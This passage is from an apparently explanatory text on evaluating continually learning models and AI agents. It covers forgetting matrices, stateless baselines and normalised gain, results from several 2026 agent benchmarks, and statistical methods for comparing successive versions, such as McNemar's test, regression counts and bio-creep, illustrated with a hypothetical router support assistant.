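In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models. They collected 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024, trained models on the first, then updated them on each of the others in turn. They scored each version on held-out pages from every period by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the score of a reference model trained on all the months. The table gives the results for a model with three billion parameters, as differences in the logarithm of perplexity. A difference of 0.145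 means that perplexity is about 16% higher than the reference model's.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new data, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half and half, with a shrinking learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retrain from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

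Training on new data alone gave the best result for the current month and the worst for older ones. Replaying old data prevented nearly all of the loss on older months but made results on current pages slightly worse. No method did well on future months, and replay made those scores slightly worse too. Li and colleagues call the first column "backward transfer", although it shows performance on old months rather than the change since training.

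The effect of replay depended on the subject. It improved performance on mathematics questions and on documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995. It reduced performance on programming questions and on documentation for PyTorch, which dates from 2016, because much of the old data came from before PyTorch existed. An evaluator who tested only general web pages would have recommended replay for every subject.

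Li and colleagues also built separate tests for Wikipedia facts that had changed between two dates and for facts that had stayed the same. The router company could also test changed and unchanged facts separately, so that the assistant isn't penalized for dropping the old returns period as it would be for forgetting how to reset a password.

In the Wikipedia tests, performance on a given month's facts often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's pages, perhaps because later pages repeated the same facts. If the company measured backward transfer from the diagonal, it would see a gain and could miss a later fall from the peak.

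### The baselines that every result needs

A score in the matrix means little without a baseline, and the first baseline is the system with no updates. In Li and colleagues' study, the model trained only on pages from May 2013 averaged 48.5% on 22 general tests of language ability. The best continually updated model reached 50.1%, so eleven more years of web pages added 1.6 points on these tests, which mostly do not depend on the date.

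The second is retraining from scratch on all the data so far. This avoids the problems of learning in sequence but takes a lot of computation, so the comparison has to include how much each method uses. On the same 22 tests, the fully retrained model scored 50.6%. On web pages, Li and colleagues' best mixture of old and new data roughly matched the series of retrained models overall, with 62% less computation. This is a good argument for updating, and it depends on measuring both performance and computation.

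The third is *joint training*, in which one model learns all the tasks in the sequence together, in random order. It shows how much of a low score comes from the difficulty of the material and how much from learning it in sequence. After one pass over the rotated digits, GEM scored .86 and joint training .83, so joint training is not always an upper limit, though it is often treated as one.

Prabhu and colleagues added a fourth baseline, GDumb, which keeps a small store of examples with about the same number from each class. When a new class arrives and the store is full, it deletes random examples from the largest class to make room. Before making predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the store alone. It is not designed to prevent forgetting. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with recent methods in the settings those methods were designed for, and it had the best accuracy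 in almost all of the experiments, often by a wide margin.

The likely reason is that building on earlier learning gave little advantage on those benchmarks, so training from scratch on a balanced sample was enough. On CLEAR's gradually changing photographs, Lin and colleagues found that GDumb did worse than the other baselines. The results in *GDumb* are therefore better evidence about the benchmarks of its time than about whether continual learning can work. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) makes a related comparison and finds that random, untrained image features beat those that networks learn online from a stream. A proposed method that beats neither baseline has not shown that its learning justifies the extra effort.

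### Choosing settings without seeing the future

Every learning method has settings, such as the learning rate or the share of old data to replay. Researchers commonly run the whole sequence of tasks many times with different settings, then report the score of the best settings on that same sequence. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) argues that this inflates results. A deployed system goes through its data stream only once, so its engineers cannot test settings on future data before choosing them.

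Cha and Cho tested how much this matters by choosing settings on one sequence of image classes and evaluating them on a second sequence with the same number of tasks but different classes. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their reported performance, and the newest ones tended to fall furthest short. Some had many settings, which makes it easier to fit one particular sequence. The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) had already described the problem and the remedy of tuning on one part of a stream and testing on another.

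The natural time to tune a live system is at the start of its lifetime. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi et al., 2024) proposes choosing settings on the first *k* percent of a system's lifetime and then keeping them fixed. In one of its tests, an agent called DQN moves a paddle to catch falling objects for ten million steps, and every 10,000 steps two parts of what it observes swap places. The first 1% of the run includes about ten of the thousand swaps. When tuned on that period, the agent did well during it, but its performance collapsed afterwards.

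DQN also collapsed when balancing a pole on a cart, a task that never changes, so unfamiliar changes can't be the whole explanation. In the paddle test, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate ten times as high as tuning on the full lifetime did. A short trial favours settings that learn fast at first, even if they damage the network later. Several techniques for preserving plasticity made the agents more robust, but this advantage would be easy to miss if every method were tuned on the full run.

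Tuning on an early part of the data usually gives lower scores, but they are closer to what a deployed system would achieve. Li and colleagues chose their settings on the first 10 of 114 months. The router company could use March's conversations to choose its learning rate and its share of old data, fix both, and report results only from April on. If it changes the settings in July after looking at June's scores, the results up to June don't count as a test of the new settings.

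## Telling learning apart from starting ability

An accuracy matrix requires testing the same material after every stage of training. A deployed agent usually meets each task only once, so its evaluators have only one score per task. High scores may reflect what the agent knew before it started.

Suppose the router company tests two agents, A and B, built on language models. Each answers the same 500 customer questions in the same order, takes notes as it goes, and is told after each answer whether it was right. A gets 84% right and B gets 70%. A may still have learned nothing during the test, because its model's training data may have included router manuals that let it answer most of the questions correctly from the start.

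### The stateless baseline and gain

A *stateless baseline* is the same system run with its state reset before every item. The company runs both agents again, but this time deletes their notes and starts a new conversation before each question. A question that is hard for A is hard in both runs, so apart from chance, any difference between A's two runs comes from what A carried over. *Gain* is the learning system's reward (the score an item earns) minus its stateless baseline's reward on the same items.

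An agent that starts near the maximum has little room to gain. *Normalised gain* therefore divides the gain by the room that was left. If *r* is the average reward with state, *r*₀ the average reward without it and *r*max the highest possible reward, then

normalised gain = (*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*max − *r*₀).

| Agent | Without notes | With notes | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 4/20 = 20% |
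| B | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 20/50 = 40% |

B has the lower score but learned more by either measure. If the company needs an agent this week, it should still choose A, because customers care about the score. Gain is negative when the notes make an agent worse.

Resetting the support assistant means restoring its launch weights and launch case file, so its stateless baseline is the March snapshot. If that snapshot gets 55% of June's questions right and the June snapshot gets 78%, the gain is 23 points and the normalised gain is 51%.

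Evaluators also have to decide where one item ends and the next begins. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents play unfamiliar games, and the baseline keeps the dialogue within an episode but discards it before the next. An agent that works out a rule halfway through an episode can use it for the rest of that episode in both the baseline run and the learning run, so the gain over the baseline includes only what the agent carries into later episodes.

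### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is a test built around this comparison. It has six tasks, each a sequence of related items.

| Task | Items | What an agent can learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the code and tests are | Few steps per fix |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map |
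| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across studies | Improvement on a simple estimate |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | How the tables store their data | Few queries per answer |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | Chips won |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Small forecast errors |

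A task had to meet three criteria for admission. Agents had to start well below the maximum score, so their models couldn't already know what there was to learn. The items had to share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase. Early items had to produce observations that helped with later ones. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the task was realistic and that a system with memory would do better. Asawa and colleagues point out that evaluators can't meet these criteria by chaining items from ordinary benchmarks, because designers choose those items to be diverse and independent.

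In the database task, an agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews without a description of the tables. Column names are abbreviated, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs three queries to find the right table scores 0.8, and an agent that remembers the table and needs only one query scores 0.93.

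After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column holds updated prices for electronics, but the old column is still there. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will get an outdated price and no error message. The task tests whether an agent can drop outdated knowledge as well as acquire new knowledge.

Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times on each task, shuffling the items within each stage where the task allowed it. They ran the stateless baseline only once, because the order of items can't affect a system that remembers nothing. But the baseline's score can still vary by chance, and the margins of error they give for gain don't include that variation.

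### Plain context against dedicated memory

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%, with its whole conversation history in context. The table compares ways of keeping experience for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested most.

| How the agent keeps experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | not tested |
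| Coding agent that condenses long conversations (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after every item | 8.6% | not tested |
| Notepad that the agent rewrites itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is true of ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 had the same gain as plain context, though a lower reward. The gap between Sonnet with plain context and Claude Code is well within the margin of error. ACE was also the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with plain context.

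Results on individual tasks show why it helps to report both reward and gain. In the radio task, every system scored about 19.8 out of 90 without memory, since an agent that sees one scan can report only the transmitters active at that moment. From this equal starting ability, scores with memory ranged from 19.8 for ACE to 46.2 for GPT-5.4 with plain context. In the bug-fixing task, ACE had the highest score, 11.6 out of 19, but only 1.6 of that was gain. Sonnet with plain context scored 9.8 but gained 2.7.

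Memory sometimes made results much worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. In the sales task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame, so it forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year. It gave too much weight to the latest feedback and too little to the sales history it had already seen.

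The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different averages from the paper's for the same 12 systems. As of late November 2026, its highest gain was 24.1%, shared by Sonnet with plain context and Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7's normalised reward was 18.3%, compared with 10.2% in the paper. For GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a higher gain than plain context, 22.4% compared with 18.9%. Neither publication explains the changes. The costs and the radio results are identical, so the leaderboard probably uses the same runs with new scores for some of the other tasks. The paper's per-task totals reproduce its 25.4% figure, so that figure is not an averaging mistake. Together, the results suggest that the best systems captured about a quarter of the available room for improvement, and that small differences in rank mean little.

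### Scores for newer models

That leaderboard includes only models from April 2026 or earlier. It has no results for Claude Fable or GPT-6, so evidence about newer models has to come from other tests.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. An agent plays the opening part of the game ten times and can take notes. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs, out of 21 objectives. The baseline is a separate run of two playthroughs in which the agent is told to score as high as possible right away. When an outside organisation audited the test in July 2026, every model's gain over the baseline was either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

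Those figures may still be too low. The auditors found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, gave agents repeated rounds of practice at four games. After each round, an agent could revise its saved tools, strategies and memories, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then tested each set of saved files in new games that the agent never learned from. In the harder version of chess, Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% before any practice and averaged 73.3% over the last five of 20 rounds. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from near zero to 36.9%. The scores before practice come from only 12 games each,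 so they are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large.

The paper defines "plasticity" as the gain on new games per $1,000 spent on learning, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Across the three board games combined, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233 and Fable 5 gained 57. Fable 5 reached the highest level, but at a higher cost per point. These rankings don't hold for every task. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its score over 40 rounds, while Sol's score fell from about 570 to 420.

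Some of these gains may come from computation rather than experience. Singh and colleagues did not test an agent that spent the same money writing chess tools without playing any practice games.

### What an agent loses as it learns

An overall gain can hide losses on some kinds of task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, looked for such losses in agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or code while their weights stay frozen. They compared three methods, all using the model Gemini 3.6 Flash:

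- ReasoningBank saves lessons from each finished task and retrieves the most similar one for a new task.
- GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt.
- Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skill files and control code, but keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on a validation set.

Each method worked through four streams of tasks, divided into blocks of 50, and the agent got no signal when a new block began. In the *topic* stream, the agent queried three databases in turn. In the *domain* stream, it moved from science experiments to using software tools and then to a database. In the *workflow* stream, the tools stayed the same but the right behaviour changed. Requests in the first block lacked necessary details, so the agent had to ask for them, while requests in the second block were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. The *compound* stream combined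 these changes.

After every block, the researchers froze a copy of the agent and tested it on held-out tasks from every group in the stream. Let *A*[*t*, *k*] be the accuracy on group *k* after *t* training tasks. The accuracy before any training, *B*[*k*], serves as the stateless baseline. If group *k*'s block ends after task *e* and the stream ends after task *T*, then for each group:

- plasticity is *A*[*e*, *k*] − *B*[*k*], the gain right after the group's own block;
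- interference is the average of max(0, *B*[*k*] − *A*[*t*, *k*]) over the checkpoints before that block, which is the harm from learning other things first;
- forgetting is max(0, *A*[*e*, *k*] − *A*[*T*, *k*]), the loss from the end of the block to the end of the stream.

Stability is the negative of the sum of interference and forgetting, so its best possible value is zero. The table gives plasticity and then stability, both in percentage points averaged over the groups in each stream.

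| Stream | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.7 / −1.1 | 1.7 / −4.8 | −2.0 / −0.3 |
| Workflow | 8.5 / −4.8 | 11.0 / −6.5 | 3.8 / −0.5 |
| Domain | 1.1 / −0.4 | 4.7 / −2.4 | 4.2 / −3.1 |
| Compound | 3.1 / −1.4 | 7.5 / −3.3 | 2.9 / −4.4 |
| Average | 3.3 / −1.9 | 6.2 / −4.3 | 2.2 / −2.1 |

Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity. In every stream, GEPA learned the most but also lost more than ReasoningBank. The pattern isn't strict, since Meta-Harness learned less than GEPA and lost more in the compound stream. Despite its losses, GEPA also finished furthest above the baseline on average, by 3.7 points.

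The large losses have clear causes. In the workflow stream, GEPA's accuracy on requests with missing details rose by 15.5 points during the block containing them, then fell by 13 points during the next. The agent had learned to ask for the missing details and did so in 29.8% of test runs. Its prompt then changed to favour acting at once, and the rate fell to 11.2%. ReasoningBank kept its old lessons intact but often retrieved the wrong ones. The two kinds of request are worded almost identically, and by the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the other block in 52% of the tests with missing details.

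Learning can also hurt performance on tasks the agent has not reached yet. In the compound stream, two blocks of database work lowered GEPA's accuracy on the incomplete requests by 6.8 points before any had arrived. By then the prompt included an instruction to explore the database, so the agent looked things up when it should have asked the user.

Many of the smaller figures in the table could be due to chance. Most accuracies come from 400 test runs, which gives a standard error of up to 2.5 points. The formulas for interference and forgetting also count every apparent improvement as zero, so random variation makes an agent look slightly unstable even if it has lost nothing.

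### Keeping files and learning from them

A reset removes everything an agent has accumulated, including ordinary files, so gain doesn't show which part helped. In November 2026, *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues) added a third condition. In *Reset*, the agent loses its files and memory before each task. In *Frozen*, it keeps them but can't run its procedure for learning from finished tasks. In *Evolving*, it keeps them and can run that procedure, if it has one.

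On tasks that test facts and rules, the coding agent OpenCode, running on GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 45.3 under Reset, 81.7 under Frozen and 87.0 under Evolving. Evolving beat Reset by nearly 42 points, but the Frozen score shows that about 36 of those points came from keeping the state without any separate learning step. Some of these tasks depend on a rule that the user explained only once, many tasks earlier, so an agent with no memory has little chance of getting them right.

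Some of the agents had no learning procedure, so they should score the same in the Frozen and Evolving conditions. Any difference gives a rough check on the size of chance effects. On the tasks that test practical skills, these differences ranged from −3.9 to +7.7 points. The runs were not repeated, and some used different software versions. A difference of seven or eight points between the two conditions is therefore weak evidence of learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) adds a plain-context baseline to isolate how much of the gain comes from maintaining a library of skills.

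*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that gain can depend on when evaluators measure it. Five agents built machine-learning models in sequences of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from task to task, and the other started each task afresh. A quarter of the way through the 30 minutes, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

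One of their measures averages the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. If two agents both reach 80 points, one after 5 minutes and the other after 20, the first averages 66.7 and the second 26.7, although their final models are equally good. All five agents gained from experience on this measure, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a much better final model, with a gain of 7.6 points, while the other four agents' final scores changed by no more than a point. A company that pays for computing time would value the faster start, but the results do not show that experience generally leads to better models.

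On one sequence of tasks, Qin and colleagues also tested whether the memory's content mattered. Each agent began every task in a new session and received summaries of its earlier work on related tasks, summaries from unrelated tasks, or nothing. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the unrelated summaries improved the final result about as much as the related ones. Those gains would have looked like the effect of relevant experience if the only comparison had been with a stateless baseline.

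AgentCL, which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2026, controls the task sequence. According to Qin and colleagues, it builds streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned in separate tasks.

### How far a measured gain can be trusted

These tests are short compared with real use. The longest task in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 items and the shortest has 12, while the router company gets thousands of questions a day. This probably favors plain context, which works best while the whole history fits into the text the model can read at once. After a few months, an agent would have to discard or condense most of its history, and a good memory system might then perform better.

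Longer tests are starting to appear. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a benchmark of 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, with workplace rules that change through user feedback. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a simulated clock for tests that cover days or weeks. The benchmark and the agent both schedule events on it, so an overnight job that tidies the agent's memory can run between two simulated days. But extra practice had little effect when Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten, so it stopped.

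The baseline can also be unfairly weak. In the database task, the reward without memory often fell to zero, and Asawa and colleagues note that much of the gain there reflects these failures. A real company using an agent on an undocumented database would write it a short guide to the tables. Comparing the learning agent with a stateless agent that has such a guide would show whether learning helps more than the guide does. Epoch's baseline avoids a related problem by telling the agent to score immediately, so it doesn't waste its two playthroughs on exploration.

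Normalised gain becomes erratic when the starting score is close to the maximum. An agent that goes from 95% to 97% has a normalised gain of 40%, and one that drops from there to 93% instead has a gain of −40%, though chance could produce either change on a 500-question test. The maximum is also sometimes uncertain. Asawa and colleagues estimated it for poker by simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy.

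Stronger models may have gained little in Qin and colleagues' study partly because they had less room to improve. Without experience, Claude Opus 5's final models averaged 79.9 points and Sonnet 4.6's averaged 70.3. The difference in gains remains after dividing each gain by the distance from the score without experience to 100, which gives about 26% for Sonnet and −4% for Opus. But noise in the data may make 100 unreachable, in which case Opus had less room to improve than this calculation assumes.

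Gain also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *Continual Learning Bench* deliberately uses tasks in which experience should help, so its gain of 25.4% does not predict the gain on an ordinary mix of office work. It also isn't comparable with the median gain of 5.3 percentage points in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which covers professional workflows. The 5.3-point figure measures the benefit of feedback and revision, and an agent can correct one report without learning anything useful for the next. The router company has to run the baseline on its own stream to estimate the gain for its customers.

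The biggest gap in this evidence concerns systems that change their weights. *Continual Learning Bench* tested none, and the other studies with detailed results here also kept weights fixed. Outsiders can't retrain most of the leading models, and repeating a test five times in different orders would require five sequences of training runs. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, adding weight updates to stored records improved the small model's score by only about two points, but one small model is weak evidence of how much a larger one would gain.

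A company that trains its own system can measure this directly. Suppose the router company tests four combinations of weights and case file on the same June questions. The launch weights get 55% right with the launch case file and 72% with the June case file. The June weights get 60% with the launch case file and 78% with the June case file, which is the full June snapshot. These scores show that the case file accounts for most of the 23-point gain, and that the company could stop the nightly weight updates and lose only six points. The scores of the two mixed versions are useful for this comparison but do not describe the service.

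## Comparing one version with the next

Gain measures what a system has learned since it started. A company that updates its system every night also needs to know whether the new version is better than the one it replaces. The router company can find out by giving both versions the same questions, as long as it can still run the old one.

### What to record about each version

To run an old version again, the company needs a complete snapshot of it. A date is not a sufficient label, because an engineer might edit the prompt at noon while the weights stay the same until the next morning. The company therefore gives each version an identifier that changes whenever any part changes, and stores these details under it:

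- the weights, and the version that the nightly job started from
- the case file and any other memory
- the full text of the prompt
- the tools, with their versions and permissions
- the data cutoff, which is the time of the last conversation the version learned from
- the settings of the nightly job, including the random seed that determines the order of its training data

The company has to keep a record of the test as well. Jarmak advises evaluators to hold the testing software and the grader fixed. Suppose a language model grades the assistant's answers, and the supplier updates that model in July. The assistant's score could rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. If the company has kept the old answers, it can regrade them with the updated model.

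Both versions also have to get the same files and tools with each question. In one experiment that Jarmak designed, the agent received an altered code repository in one arm and the original in the other. The tasks had the same names in both arms but were different, so she treated the planned comparison as invalid. A comparison of two assistants would be invalid for the same reason if the old one could look up a customer's router model and the new one could not because the lookup service was down.

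### When users hold different states

Suppose the company gives each business client a separate memory. An update changes the shared weights but leaves each client's memory in place. If the company compares client A before the update with client B after it, it can't separate the effect of the update from the effects of different memories and questions. Average ratings from before and after the update have the same problem if some clients joined or left in between.

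The company can still compare the two versions within each client. It copies the client's memory, attaches one copy to the old weights and another to the new, and asks both versions the same questions. It then averages the differences across clients. Questions from the same client depend on the same memory, so 1,000 questions from 50 clients provide less information than 1,000 questions from 1,000 clients. The company should calculate the margin of error from the 50 clients' average differences.

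This comparison describes only the first day after the update, because the old version wrote all the notes. The new version may take better or worse notes, and the company can't see the effect until the new version has used its own notes for a while.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

Suppose two versions of the support assistant answer the same 1,000 held-out questions. The old version gets 820 right and the new one 830. The company compares the results question by question because it can't tell from the totals how many answers changed.

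| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 790 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 140 |

The update repaired 40 answers and broke 30. The other 930 questions don't help to decide which version is better, because both versions were right or both were wrong. If the update made no difference overall, each of the 70 changed answers would be equally likely to be a repair or a break, like the toss of a coin. In 70 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. *McNemar's test* divides the observed difference by this number:

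*z* = (40 − 30) / √(40 + 30) ≈ 1.2.

The usual threshold is 1.96, which chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. The company has therefore not established that the new version is better. To pass the threshold, at least 44 of the 70 changed answers would have to be repairs. Also, 30 customers with these questions would now get a wrong answer where they used to get a right one.

A margin of error is more informative than a pass or fail. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, give the variance of the net gain over *n* questions as

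*n* [*p*F + *p*R − (*p*F − *p*R)²],

where *p*F is the share of questions repaired and *p*R the share broken. For the assistant this is 1,000 × (0.07 − 0.0001) = 69.9, so the 95% range runs from 6 fewer right answers to 26 more.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. If the company had given each version its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would have been 1.7 percentage points. Using the same questions for both reduces it to 0.84 points. Separate samples would have to be about four times as large to match that. Even with pairing, if 7% of answers change with each update, the company needs about 5,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point.

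McNemar's test applies to answers that are either right or wrong. If staff grade answers from 1 to 5, the company can subtract the old version's grade from the new version's for each question and test whether the average difference is above zero.

### Regressions and churn

A *regression*, or negative flip, is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Published regression rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all items, which gives 30/1,000, or 3%, for the assistant. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old version got right, which gives 30/820, or 3.7%. The gap is much larger when the old version got only a third of the items right.

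*Prediction churn* is the share of items on which two versions give different outputs, whether the change helps or not. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats a switch from one wrong answer to another as harmless. That is reasonable for sorting photographs, but a support assistant's wrong answers can do more or less damage, from wasting five minutes of a customer's time to leading them to erase their router's settings.

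Churn also makes real improvements harder to detect. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, describes updates that add wins and losses that cancel out. If the assistant's update had fixed 12 answers and broken 2, the net gain would still have been 10, but *z* would have been 10/√14, or about 2.7, and the company could have been fairly confident in the gain.

Some churn occurs even when a model is retrained in the same way. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were changes from right to wrong, replacing one network with the other would break 5.2% of all answers without improving accuracy. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) suggests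 treating the difference between two retrainings of one model as the minimum to expect between versions. The router company can find this minimum by running its nightly job twice with different seeds. If an update breaks no more answers than a rerun does, the new data is probably not the cause.

An update can raise a language model's average score and still cause many regressions. Sheng and Lu tested five updates of small open models (about 7 to 9 billion parameters) on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The updates made 25% to 29% of the previously right answers wrong. Replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 raised the score by only 2.1 points because about 428 wrong answers became right while 365 of the 1,245 right answers became wrong. Updating Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised the score by 14.2 points but still made a quarter of the right answers wrong. On simpler school mathematics, the Qwen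 update did so for only 2.6% of the right answers.

Some of the multiple-choice losses were probably on questions that the old version had guessed correctly. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% right. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reduced the role of luck by asking each of 2,000 questions ten times. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, the paper counted 306 questions as reliably improved and 254 as reliably worse. A change of only two answers in ten was enough to count, but the median change among these questions was nine in ten, which chance can't plausibly explain.

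Asking each question only once shows only roughly which ones changed. Cacioli tested this on the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The single-answer test flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over ten answers. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The router company could ask every question once to get the overall score, then repeat the ones that seem to have broken before anyone investigates them. This would still miss questions that the assistant now answers less reliably but happened to get right.

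The number of regressions also depends on what counts as right. Irankhah and Arif compared a keyword search engine with newer neural ones that might replace it in a question-answering system. They used questions that require combining facts from several passages. When success meant finding at least one relevant passage in the top ten results, the neural engines failed on about 2% of the searches where the keyword engine had succeeded. When success meant finding every relevant passage, the figure was 12% to 17%. The assistant's regression count could vary similarly, depending on whether an answer only has to mention the right fault or has to solve the customer's problem.

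Engineers can reduce regressions, but they often lose some repairs as a result. On a set of general-knowledge questions, one of the new search engines repaired 1,422 failures and broke 63 successes. Merging its results with those of the old engine reduced the broken successes to 12, but it also reduced the repairs to 1,009, so the net gain fell from 1,359 to 997. Yan and colleagues did better by training a new image classifier to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one got right. Regressions fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the error rate barely changed.

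### A change of habit can look like a loss of ability

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which people were using through ChatGPT. In the first draft of their study, accuracy on one task, saying whether a number was prime, fell from 98% to 2%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On a test of only primes, a change in the default answer looks like a total loss of ability. Cacioli notes that accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime. The criticism therefore explains why the first result was so extreme better than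 it explains the whole change.

The router company could make the same mistake with refunds. If every refund question in its test set comes from a customer entitled to a refund, an assistant that starts offering refunds to everybody will appear to improve. The set also needs questions from customers who are not entitled to one.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the company accepts any update that is no more than one point worse than the version it replaces, because a small loss is hard to detect and the update may be cheaper to run. If the assistant starts at 83% and each of ten updates loses one point, all ten pass and the assistant ends at 73%.

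A new drug can win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, then serve as the standard for the next. Drug researchers call the gradual decline that can result *bio-creep*. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for software that detects a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points.

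In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between stretches of decline and improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation. Specificity was nearly the same.

| What each update had to be acceptable against | Steadily declining proposals | Proposals that rose and fell |
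|---|---|---|
| The previous approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Testing only against the previous version let the declining proposals through, and sensitivity fell by about seven points over roughly ten approved versions. Testing only against the original prevented this decline, but in the second simulation it allowed software that had improved well beyond the original to lose most of that improvement. Testing against every approved version worked in both simulations.

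The stricter rule slows down good updates. When every proposed update was four points better than the current version on both measures, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 75.3% under this rule and 77.1% with tests against only the previous version. The rule's guarantees also assume a stable population. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the rule did worse on average than never updating. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore proposes a method that adjusts how readily it approves updates as new data arrives.

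A company that updates its system every night soon has too many versions to compare each new one with all the earlier ones. The router company can instead compare each candidate with last night's version, the launch version and the best version so far. It has to run all of them on the same current questions, because the best version may have earned its old score in a month when the questions were easier.

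Comparisons with the fixed references also reveal losses too small for any nightly test to detect. If the assistant loses 0.05 points a night, a test with a standard error of 0.84 points will almost certainly miss the change. But the loss adds up to 4.5 points after three months and 18 points after a year. A comparison with the launch version could easily detect the three-month loss if the launch version still answers the questions properly. If drift has made the launch version much worse, the best recent version is a more demanding reference.

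### Running fixed and fresh questions side by side

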